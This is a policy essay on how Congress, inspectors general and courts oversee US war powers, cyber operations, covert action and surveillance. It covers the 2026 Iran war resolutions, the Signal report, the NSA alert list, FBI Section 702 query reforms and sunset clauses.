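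On June 23 the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to withdraw forces from the Iran war. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called this the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. But the 2019 Yemen measure had also passed both chambers, so this was a first only for concurrent resolutions. The White House disputed the resolution's validity, and Trump ignored it. The next day he berated Republican senators over lunch, and several then changed sides to defeat a separate measure.

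The ceasefire collapsed in July. The House passed further resolutions that month and in September, the latter by 220 to 204, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). The September vote was 63 short of two-thirds of those voting. The Senate rejected House-passed resolutions by one vote in September and by 48 to 51 in November, after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections. Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted yes in September but no in November. He told CBS News, in *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, that the measure would not go to the president, "so it's just a statement from Congress."

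Opponents of this war had advantages that opponents of a secret cyber operation would lack. The war was public and unpopular, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it had cost about $38 billion by August 1. Trump had filed his first report on time, and both chambers had voted at least once to end the war. The fighting went on anyway, so prompt notice alone can do little to stop an operation that a president wants to continue.

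### Money

Congress has more leverage over spending, because a president who wants new money for a war needs Congress to pass a bill. In 1973 Nixon vetoed a first attempt to cut off funds for bombing Cambodia. He then accepted a cutoff that took effect on August 15, because Congress had attached it to spending bills he needed, and the bombing stopped that day.

A similar fight may be coming over Iran. Republicans sought up to $73 billion for the war, but their plan stalled in the Senate because it also included money for a disputed voting bill, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. Murray reported in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January 2027, were considering using government funding bills to stop the war. Congress had until December 11 to pass a stopgap.

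Funding can also help a president continue an operation. In 1999 the Clinton administration kept bombing in Kosovo beyond 60 days on the basis that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it, even though under the War Powers Resolution a law authorises hostilities only if it does so specifically.

Congress can withhold smaller sums to get information. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a provision in the Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would limit travel funds until the Secretary of Defense delivers reports on how the Pentagon develops software. Congress could attach the same mild penalty to late or missing cyber notices, which currently carry none.

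These powers are slow to use, and they depend on Congress passing a measure. War on the Rocks argued in autumn 2026 that Congress cannot itself enforce a statute against an administration that refuses to obey it, and must rely on appropriations, oversight and, in extreme cases, impeachment. It reported that the administration had rejected some requirements of the fiscal 2026 defense act outright. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's next defense bill in protest over Iran, which also delayed the bill's reporting requirements and travel limits.

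The power of the purse is poorly suited to checking a single cyber operation. A cyberattack can cost far less than an air campaign, so the Pentagon may never need to ask for extra money to carry it out. Cutting Cyber Command's budget over one bad operation would also weaken the defence of American networks.

### No clock for cyber operations

A notice under section 395 starts no clock of its own, and the operations it reports will rarely start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, because the section mainly covers operations outside hostilities. Bridgeman makes the related point that cyber operations can escape the Resolution's reporting rules altogether, because the military can conduct them remotely, without sending forces into foreign territory.

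Congress could add a 60-day limit, but it would affect only operations that last longer than that. Wiping a server might take Cyber Command nine minutes, so the operation would be over long before the deadline. But if Cyber Command corrupted a foreign army's delivery records every day from July to October, a limit that started with the first corrupted record would force a decision in September on whether to continue. That might be worth having, although the Pentagon could describe each day's corruption as a separate operation, much as the Reagan administration did with its clashes in the Gulf.

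| | War Powers report | Cyber notice | Covert-action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | The four defense committees | The intelligence committees, or as few as eight members |
| When | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours after the operation | Normally before the action, otherwise "in a timely fashion" |
| Does it limit how long the operation can last? | 60 days, if it involves hostilities | No | No |
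| Can the public usually read it? | Yes | No | No |

### Covert action and a notice that never came

Covert action has a stricter rule on advance notice. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, the president must approve each covert action in a written finding and normally inform the intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit this notice to eight members, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion," which the statute does not define as a number of days.

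Telling so few people makes the notice much harder to use. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a similarly restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of his objection more than two years later, after the *New York Times* revealed the programme.

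The Iran-Contra affair shows how loosely officials could interpret the word "timely". In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Reagan administration officials later secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that told the CIA's director not to inform Congress of the arms sales. The administration had still not notified the intelligence committees in November, when a Lebanese magazine broke the story. In an opinion that December, the Justice Department argued that the law gave the president virtually unlimited discretion over when to tell them.

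The Iran-Contra affair had serious consequences, but they followed from a magazine's reporting, not from the duty to notify. Congress held months of hearings, and a special prosecutor brought criminal charges against senior officials. Appeals courts later overturned the convictions of two central figures, John Poindexter and Oliver North, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people. In 1991 Congress required findings to be in writing and barred presidents from approving a covert action retroactively, but it kept the word "timely" in the notification requirement.

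Section 395 sets a fixed deadline of 48 hours, so an official could hardly claim that a ten-month delay met it. But the deadline doesn't protect against an official who decides to send nothing, because the committees wouldn't know that a notice was due.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz, is an influential account of how Congress finds out about misconduct. In what they call police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities for violations, for instance through hearings and studies. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

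McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms to police patrols, and that many critics mistook this preference for neglect of oversight. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and they can still miss the violations that voters care about. With a fire alarm, other people do much of the work of finding the problem, and the legislator gets credit for fixing it. A farmer who loses a subsidy will complain to his representative without a hearing to prompt him.

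The cyber notice fits neither type well. It cannot work as a fire alarm because the people an operation harms are usually abroad, may not know who attacked them, and have no representative in Congress. It isn't quite a patrol either, because the Pentagon decides which operations are risky enough to report. The members of Congress who receive the notices may read them but may not discuss them with anyone. The quarterly briefing is closer to a patrol because it covers all offensive operations.

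Outsiders can still discover an operation by accident. In 2010 private security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and published detailed analyses of it. Journalists later reported that the United States and Israel had built it. If someone leaks an operation, the immediate notice that section 395 requires may at least prepare the committees for questions from colleagues and reporters. But Congress can't plan oversight around leaks, because the least conspicuous operations are also the least likely to leak.

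McCubbins and Schwartz's argument also helps explain why committees may do little with a notice even when they could do more. Careful work on a secret document takes time and wins no votes, because the member cannot tell constituents about it.

### Does the duty to report make officials more careful?

The best reply to these objections is Chesney's point that officials may take more care when they expect outsiders to learn what they did. A notice requirement could then affect their decisions before anyone sends a notice, but the evidence for this effect is thin even where the reports are public.

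Bridgeman found that Congress had authorised the start of each major American war since Vietnam: the Gulf War in 1991, the war that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. She suggests that the 48-hour reports and the 60-day clock together "arguably" deterred presidents from starting major wars alone, but she stresses that her data cannot prove it. A president might instead seek a vote to share the blame. Trump has since fought the Iran war for months without authorisation, which weakens the pattern. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress believe the Resolution has at times restrained presidents, but those members have an interest in the answer.

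The duty can also push officials toward creative legal arguments. In the summer of 2014 President Obama sent Congress a series of reports on strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. In September, shortly before the first 60 days ran out, he claimed that the campaign was already covered by the authorisation Congress had passed in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The bombing continued, and Bridgeman leaves open whether this was the Resolution working as intended or an incentive to stretch an old law.

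Presidents have mostly kept sending the reports even while resisting the deadline, perhaps because reporting is little burden to them. The reports give Congress information it can use later. The clearest example for cyber operations came in 2019, when the House committee's complaint about how the Pentagon was applying the notice rule led Congress to rewrite the rule within months. The rewrite changed what the Pentagon had to report but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not change what Cyber Command did.

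The Senate must confirm promotions to general and admiral, and the Senate Armed Services Committee, which receives the cyber notices, considers the nominations first. A commander who hopes for further promotion would be unwise to mislead the committee. Its role in promotions is probably its best chance of influencing a decision before an operation starts, although there is no public evidence that anyone has ever lost a promotion because of a cyber notice.

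## Inspector-general and compliance review

A committee that receives a cyber notice learns only what the Pentagon chose to include. An inspector general (IG) can read the planning files, messages and legal advice behind an operation, and question the people who ran it. An IG could, for example, compare the ratings of every operation that planners judged low risk in a given year with what happened. That would test the weakest point of the 48-hour rule, and the committees probably don't have the staff to do it themselves. But an IG can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon's IG works under a Secretary who can stop reviews of secret operations.

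### How a review runs

An inspector general (IG) can open a review on their own initiative, after an employee's complaint, or at the request of members of Congress. Congress can also order a review by statute, as it did in 2024 when it gave the Justice Department's IG 545 days to report on the FBI's searches of surveillance data. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an IG normally may not reveal who complained. Managers may not punish an employee for complaining, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true.

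The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) illustrates how reviewers gather evidence. Its staff read court opinions, audits, internal messages and training materials, watched demonstrations of the search systems, and interviewed 26 people. They relied on Justice Department lawyers who had already audited the searches, rather than judging individual searches themselves.

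Senior officials are harder to question than their staff. The Pentagon's IG can subpoena outside witnesses after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice, but must use other means to get testimony from federal employees. A superior can order most employees to cooperate, but nobody in the Pentagon can give that order to the Secretary. At the FBI, Deputy Director Dan Bongino declined a voluntary interview for the review of searches. The IG decided not to try to compel him, mainly because he had been in the job for only a short part of the period under review.

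Before an IG publishes a report, the department reads a draft, corrects errors, marks classified passages and responds to the recommendations. The Pentagon's IG calls a recommendation "unresolved" if managers have not agreed to act on it, "resolved" if they have agreed, and "closed" once the IG has verified that they acted. An IG reports to Congress twice a year, and the Secretary forwards the Pentagon IG's reports. A department that ignores a recommendation may therefore have to explain itself to a committee, but the law imposes no other penalty.

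The FBI had been considering whether to let supervisors who are not lawyers approve searches for Americans' information. After reading the inspector general's draft, it told the reviewers that Bongino had recently decided against this for the time being. The timing suggests that the draft may have influenced his decision before the public saw it, though the FBI did not say so.

### The Secretary's power to stop a review

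Under the *Inspectors General* chapter of the U.S. Code, the president appoints each inspector general (IG) with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The IG works under the general supervision of the agency's head, but in most agencies the head may not prevent or prohibit an audit, an investigation or a subpoena.

As an exception, the Secretary of Defense has authority, direction and control over any IG audit or investigation that needs information on sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, or certain criminal investigations by other Pentagon units. The same applies to any other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. He can forbid the IG to start or finish such a review, see the information or issue a subpoena if he determines that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. Almost any review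 of an offensive cyber operation would need information on sensitive operational plans and intelligence.

After the Secretary blocks a review, the inspector general has 30 days to notify the Armed Services committees of both chambers, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House oversight committee. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons. Two of these committees do not receive cyber notices, so they could learn of a blocked review without having heard of the operation behind it.

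One advantage of this duty over the 48-hour cyber notice is that the IG sends the first statement, so an official cannot hide the use of the power by staying silent. But neither statement lifts the block, and the committees would have to rely on hearings, budgets and new laws. The power can also affect reviews without being used, because an IG who expects the Secretary to block a review may choose a different subject, leaving nothing to report.

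### The Signal report

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let investigators finish one review of his own conduct. On March 15, 2025, about two hours before the first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, he used his personal phone to send the launch and strike times of American aircraft to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the president's national security adviser had invited.

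*The Atlantic*, the journalist's magazine, published its first article on March 24. Two days later, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General (2025) completed its report on December 2, 262 days after the message and 251 days after the senators' request. The office released it on December 4, as Lawfare noted.

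The reviewers had trouble getting the evidence. A senior official refused to hand over Hegseth's phone. The Pentagon supplied part of the chat, but Signal had automatically deleted other messages before anyone copied them. The department also held a fuller version from the White House but declined to share it, saying it had not created the record. Hegseth refused an interview and sent a written statement in July. The IG therefore had to rely on a magazine to reconstruct part of the Secretary's correspondence.

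The inspector general (IG) found that some of what Hegseth sent matched an email that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had classified as secret. Since a defense secretary may declassify such information, the IG accepted that Hegseth could decide it needed no protection. But the IG found that he had broken a Pentagon instruction that forbids officials to conduct business on personal devices or send nonpublic information over unapproved apps, and that he and his office had failed to keep the messages as federal law requires. The IG wrote that using a personal phone this way could have endangered personnel and the mission. News From The States reported that eight officials told the investigators Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which members allegedly discussed official business.

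The report's only recommendation concerned Central Command. Its commander had sent his email over the secure network but had marked it as secret only at the top and bottom, not paragraph by paragraph, so the IG asked the command's security office to review its procedures. The office showed that it already trained people to mark each paragraph, and the IG closed the recommendation before the report came out. The IG made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because it considered this one instance of a department-wide problem. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials.

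Both parties claimed the report supported them (Breaking Defense, 2025). Hegseth's team called it a "total exoneration" and Democratic critics called it "damning", according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Signalgate’ report lands today, intensifying fight over Hegseth’s messaging*.

The report did very little to discipline official conduct. The strikes were long over, the IG proposed no consequence for the Secretary, and the rules stayed as they were. Training might change how the next official behaves, but there is only modest reason to hope so when the official who broke the rules was in charge of them. The review also depended on the national security adviser accidentally inviting a journalist. If he had invited another official instead, the messages could have been automatically deleted before any reviewer knew of them.

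The senators had also asked how the Pentagon's policies differed from those of the White House and the intelligence agencies. The IG did not answer, because he had no jurisdiction outside the department. The same limit would apply to a review of a cyber operation that several agencies planned together.

### Dismissing the reviewer

Steven Stebbins signed the Signal report as acting inspector general. Robert Storch, the Senate-confirmed inspector general, was one of more than a dozen IGs President Trump dismissed on January 24, 2025. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

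Congress amended the law in 2022 to make such dismissals harder, after Trump removed inspectors general in his first term and gave little reason beyond a loss of confidence. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice before a removal takes effect, with "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime quoted the amendment. Trump gave neither for the January 2025 dismissals. Storch and seven others sued in February.

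The Justice Department argued that the president could remove an inspector general (IG) "at any time and with no preconditions". Its lawyers pointed out that the requirement to notify Congress is in a separate sentence from the power of removal, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the IGs. She wrote that a failure to notify Congress was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", and did not justify an injunction.

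The IG law requires notice before the act, whereas the cyber law requires it afterwards. Still, the ruling is evidence of what may happen when the executive branch ignores a duty to notify Congress and someone is able to sue. The court declared that the dismissals broke the law but let them stand. Reinstatement might not have achieved much, since Trump could have sent the notice and dismissed the same people 30 days later.

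Reyes postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court has since struck down the limits on a president's reasons for dismissing commissioners, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The IG law sets no such limits and requires only notice and an explanation, so the decision does not obviously settle the IGs' case. However, it does make it harder for Congress to give IGs stronger protection.

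The IGs' lawsuit was still open in August 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. For now, a president can in practice remove an IG overnight and risk little more than a dispute over pay. This is bound to worry any IG deciding whether to open a review that the president would dislike. The Signal report, in which an acting IG publicly criticised the Secretary less than a year after the dismissals, is evidence that the dismissals did not silence IGs entirely. But nobody outside these offices can count the reviews that IGs decided not to open.

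### The NSA's alert list

Review becomes harder when software applies a legal rule many times a day. Two cases from American surveillance show how. In both, the main reviewers were lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who check whether intelligence agencies comply with the law. They must report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and supervises some kinds of surveillance.

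In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone said. Because most of the people in them were not suspected of anything, the court let the NSA search the records with a phone number only if there was a "reasonable articulable suspicion", based on specific facts, that the number was linked to a terrorist group. The court also had to reapprove the programme about every 90 days.

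The NSA kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the newly arrived records and produced an alert when a number matched. Analysts could investigate a match further only if the number had met the suspicion standard. But the daily comparison used every number on the list, including those that had never met the standard.

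On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, about 11 percent, met the standard, according to a government figure that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court cited in its March 2 order. An NSA document confirms the figure, listing 1,935 approved identifiers and 15,900 unapproved ones. The court found that the problem dated from the programme's earliest days, so the unlawful comparisons had gone on for about 32 months.

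They came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on January 9, 2009, where the alert list came up. According to a Justice Department memorandum (2009), the lawyers emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked. Six days later the department notified the court.

Judge Reggie Walton demanded explanations from senior officials, including the NSA's inspector general. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) also asked for the name and title of everyone in the executive branch who had known that the list contained unreviewed numbers. The NSA said its staff had thought the suspicion standard applied only to searches of stored records, not to the screening of new ones. Walton did not accept this explanation, and in his March order he found that the daily comparisons had contradicted the court's order and the sworn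 statements of several officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*.

Such a fault could last because the software automatically repeated an error based on one misunderstanding every day, without any analyst having to break a rule. An auditor who sampled the analysts' own searches might have found them all in order. Meanwhile, the court renewed the programme about ten times based on descriptions that did not match the software.

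Once it learned of the violations, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quickly took away the NSA's power to decide for itself which numbers met the standard, and required the government to file a motion for permission to search with specific numbers. If someone's life was in danger, the NSA could search first and notify the court by the end of the next business day. Judge Walton had already told the agency to look for similar problems in its collection of internet records, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (February 2009)* recounts. In April the NSA reported that analysts had broken the telephone-records rules in other ways.

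The court relaxed its control within the year. By October 30, Walton was allowing authorised analysts to share their search results with trained colleagues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The Justice Department's notice made the remedy possible, but the remedy came mainly from the court's power. The programme could not continue without the court's approval, so Walton could impose a condition and expect the NSA to meet it. An IG has no such power, and a congressional committee would need a new law. But the court depended on what the agency told it, so holding the same power for the previous 32 months had not led to a remedy.

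### FBI searches and the changed default

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed for two years in April 2024, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. When a target writes to an American, the American's messages end up in the collection too. The FBI receives only a small part of the collection (3.67 percent of targets in 2024), but its staff can search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address, in what the law calls a U.S. person query.

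A search is lawful only if the agent is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and chooses search terms that don't bring up too much else. From about 2016, the Justice Department's lawyers found a growing number of searches that did not meet these conditions. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

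The FBI's first remedy did not work well. From 2019 agents had to justify each U.S. person query before they could see the results, but they could pick a reason from a drop-down menu. The court later doubted whether this produced a real statement of facts. In 2020 and 2021 the lawyers were still finding serious violations, including searches for people arrested during protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's software let an agent run many search terms under a single justification, called a "batch job", so one bad decision could lead to thousands of unlawful searches.

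Some agents also searched Section 702 data without intending to, or even knowing that they had, because the systems included it unless the agent chose to leave it out. Agents often searched several databases at once, and the FBI had designed the systems this way so that they would not miss a threat.

In April 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland ordered the FBI to fix its systemic errors, and his deputy then directed it to change its systems. The FBI reversed the default in one system in June and in the other in August, so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. The FBI later added a reminder for agents who had left the data out, which reduced the risk that they would miss something.

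The number of searches then fell steeply, although a change in how they were counted makes the fall hard to measure. The earliest figures come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. Newsday (2025) published the official figures for 2023 and 2024, and The Record reported the latest figure from an FBI letter to Congress.

| Period | U.S. person queries | Counting method |
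|---|---|---|
| Year to November 2021 | 3.4 million | Probably includes repeated searches |
| Year to November 2022 | About 204,000 | Probably includes repeated searches |
| 2022, second figure | About 119,000 | Probably leaves out repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Leaves out repeats |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out repeats and some untracked searches |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out repeats and some untracked searches |

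The two figures for 2022, 119,000 and 204,000, most likely describe the same searches. The FBI's published totals now count a search term once even if agents ran it several times. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General put the fall from 2022 to 2023 at over 50 percent, which fits a drop from 119,000 to 57,094 much better than a drop from 204,000. The same office counted 9,089 U.S. person queries in the year beginning April 2024. Its total is higher than the published ones, perhaps partly because it includes repeats.

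By the older counting method, searches fell by 94 percent in the first full year after the change of default. The new default cannot explain the whole drop, because intelligence officials attributed about 1.9 million of the searches in the 2021 figure to batches that looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. Without those searches, the total still fell sharply, from roughly 1.5 million to 204,000. In June 2021, the month it changed the first default, the FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and the published totals don't show how much each change contributed.

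The new default still probably deserves much of the credit for ending accidental searches, because an agent who gives no thought to Section 702 does not search the data. Training works only if an agent remembers it, and an audit finds a mistake only after the agent has made it.

The later declines must have other causes, because the default had not changed again. In September 2023 the FBI removed surveillance data from its broadest search tool and extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of queries. Since April 2024 agents have needed prior approval for nearly every U.S. person query, and the FBI lets only lawyers give it.

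Since 2023, FBI agents who repeatedly run careless searches can lose their access to the data or their post. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, the FBI now immediately suspends the access of anyone involved in a violation.

Compliance has improved too. Of the 9,089 searches the IG counted, the lawyers found 127 that broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Only 68 of these failed the legal conditions for a search, and 37 of the 68 were typing errors. In 18 cases the agent had too few facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations were searches made without the required approval. The IG warned that one year of data was not enough to show that the improvement would last.

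The reforms may have deterred too many searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, inferred from the decline in searches that the reforms were discouraging unnecessary ones, but it worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the IG that they were very concerned about missing critical threats. Their views are anecdotal, and the IG did not investigate the causes of the decline. Still, this is better evidence of deterrence than anything on the public record about cyber notices. It comes from a system in which a lawyer checks every search the FBI labels as a U.S. person query and a careless agent can lose access.

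Review was necessary for all this but was slow to have an effect. The IG concluded that oversight brought the problems to light, and the sequence of events supports this. The lawyers reported the violations, the court criticised the FBI, and Attorney General Garland cited the court's opinion when he gave his order. But the lawyers had been finding serious problems for about five years by then, and the court never took over the approval of searches as it had with the NSA. Once Garland gave the order, the FBI changed both defaults in about four months.

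The FBI's own reviewers are in a weaker position now. In 2020 the bureau created an Office of Internal Auditing to check searches, among other things, but the office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI planned to merge it into another division and abolish its director's post. The director resigned the following month.

### Searches that nobody counted

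The compliance rates cover only searches that the FBI recognised as searches. The IG also found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main database had generated queries that the bureau did not track. An agent could run a search and then use the tool to narrow the results to particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that officials did not at first regard the narrowing as a separate query. The Justice Department later decided that it was.

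Just Security concludes from this that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, and that the apparent decline should not be counted as a success. The second conclusion probably goes too far. The searches that lawyers examined complied far more often than those of 2021, and there would have to be a great many untracked searches to offset a fall from millions. But the criticism of the totals is correct, and it also applies to the compliance rate, because agents who used the filter could search for an American without the written justification and lawyer's approval that the law required.

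The problem may have continued. In 2026 the surveillance court issued an opinion, still classified, on similar tools. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on these searches, the Justice Department had shut down the first filtering tool, but the FBI kept using another without following the rules. The NSA and the CIA reportedly used similar tools. Outsiders cannot check these accounts until the court releases the opinion.

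In 2006 the NSA did not think that comparing new records with its alert list counted as a search under the court's order, and nearly two decades later the FBI did not think that filtering results with its tool counted as a query. Both agencies had rules for searches and people who checked them, but operators had put what the software did in a different category. Auditors who work from a log of searches cannot find a search that the system never recorded as one. Reviewers of AI agents will often face the same limit, because they will have to work from logs of actions. The lawyers found the NSA's fault in 2009 because they asked the agency how its software worked.

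## Expiry dates on delegated powers

Reviewers can recommend changes to a power, but its holder can often put off making them, because the power continues either way. A sunset clause removes that advantage, since the holder must return to the legislature with evidence that the power is worth renewing.

The clause also changes who needs the votes. Opponents of a permanent power usually have to overcome a veto to end it, much like the opponents of the Iran war. With a sunset, supporters need both chambers and the president to renew it, and either chamber can end the power by voting no or not voting.

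How much an expiry date worries the holder of a power depends on the length of the term, the evidence legislators see, and what happens if the power lapses. A short term makes the holder seek renewal often but leaves little time to gather evidence. The organisation seeking renewal holds much of that evidence, so legislators may see only the favourable part unless a court or an inspector general has reported first. If every operation must stop when the power expires, legislators may renew almost anything to avoid blame for the next attack. If existing orders run on for a year, legislators can refuse renewal without immediately stopping those operations, which also makes it easier for the holder to wait.

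Leaders can also attach a renewal to a bill that Congress can hardly reject, such as the annual defense act or a stopgap funding bill. The school caretaker's permission to call a plumber lapses every summer, but if the governors renew it in the same vote as the whole school budget, nobody is likely to question it.

### Section 702

Congress enacted Section 702, the surveillance power behind the FBI searches, in 2008. It renewed the power without changes for five years in 2012, then for six years in January 2018 and two years in April 2024. The Senate majority for renewal shrank each time, from 73–23 to 65–34 to 60–34. In 2024, House leaders wanted five years but settled for two to win over critics in their own party.

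In 2024, Congress ordered the inspector general to report on the FBI's searches. The report was due about six months before the new expiry date of April 20, 2026. Legislators therefore had an independent account to read before they voted, but they still could not agree on a long renewal.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Five years, then 18 months | Both failed in the House | Congress extended the power to April 30 |
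| April 29 | Three years, with changes | House 235–191 | The Senate did not pass it |
| April 30 | Extension to June 12 | Senate voice vote, House 261–111 | Passed |
| June 5 | Taking up a long-term renewal | Senate 47–52 | Failed |
| June 11 | Another short extension, without changes | House 198–218 | Failed, and the power lapsed the next day |

The three-year bill would have required the intelligence director's office to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American's information. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, it also included criminal penalties for knowing violations and required FBI lawyers, not supervisors, to approve searches. The FBI already lets only lawyers approve them, so that requirement would mainly have prevented the bureau from reversing that practice.

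Privacy was one reason for the defeats, as Republicans such as Thomas Massie wanted the FBI to obtain a warrant before searching for Americans' messages and their leaders would not add that requirement. The other was Trump's decision, ten days before the June deadline, to choose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official without intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reported that until then there had been hope of a three-year extension with support from the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. On June 17, Trump also said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated election bill. The deadline gave leverage to people with other demands as well as to critics of the FBI.

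### After the lapse

Collection continued after the deadline, although Senate Majority Leader John Thune had warned that the programme would go dark. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that about 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders and directives to communications companies in force until they expire. The companies also keep their protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that it can run until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

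Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, slightly overstated the case when he said in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) that nobody had ever tested this arrangement in court. In 2008 the surveillance court held that a directive issued under an expired predecessor law, which had a similar transition clause, remained in force.

Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence after the lapse, testified that autumn that it had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might begin to refuse. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were in no rush, partly because collection was continuing. The transition clause had prevented an abrupt gap in intelligence, but it had also removed much of the reason to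 reach a settlement.

The firmer deadline is therefore in March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But in June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance in the gap. An expiry date constrains a president much less if he can replace the expired statute with his own order.

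Congress and the public also lack a surveillance court ruling that the government was legally required to declassify. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had missed the deadline. A Homeland Security News Wire commentary, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, objects that the FBI is advertising a compliance rate above 99 percent while the court's criticism of unlogged searches stays secret. The complaint is fair whatever the ruling contains, because Congress is supposed to base a renewal vote on this kind of evidence.

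By early December 2026 Congress had not restored Section 702. Himes wanted Republicans to renew it before Democrats took over both chambers in January, because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. Baratta's (2026) *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the defense bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected that this would avoid an open debate, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*. Himes's remark supports their objection, since he wanted an early vote to avoid the changes a later one would bring.

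### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects private companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats with the government or each other. It delegates no operational authority, but its sunset works the same way as one on a delegated power. Congress passed the act as part of a spending bill in December 2015 and set it to expire on September 30, 2025.

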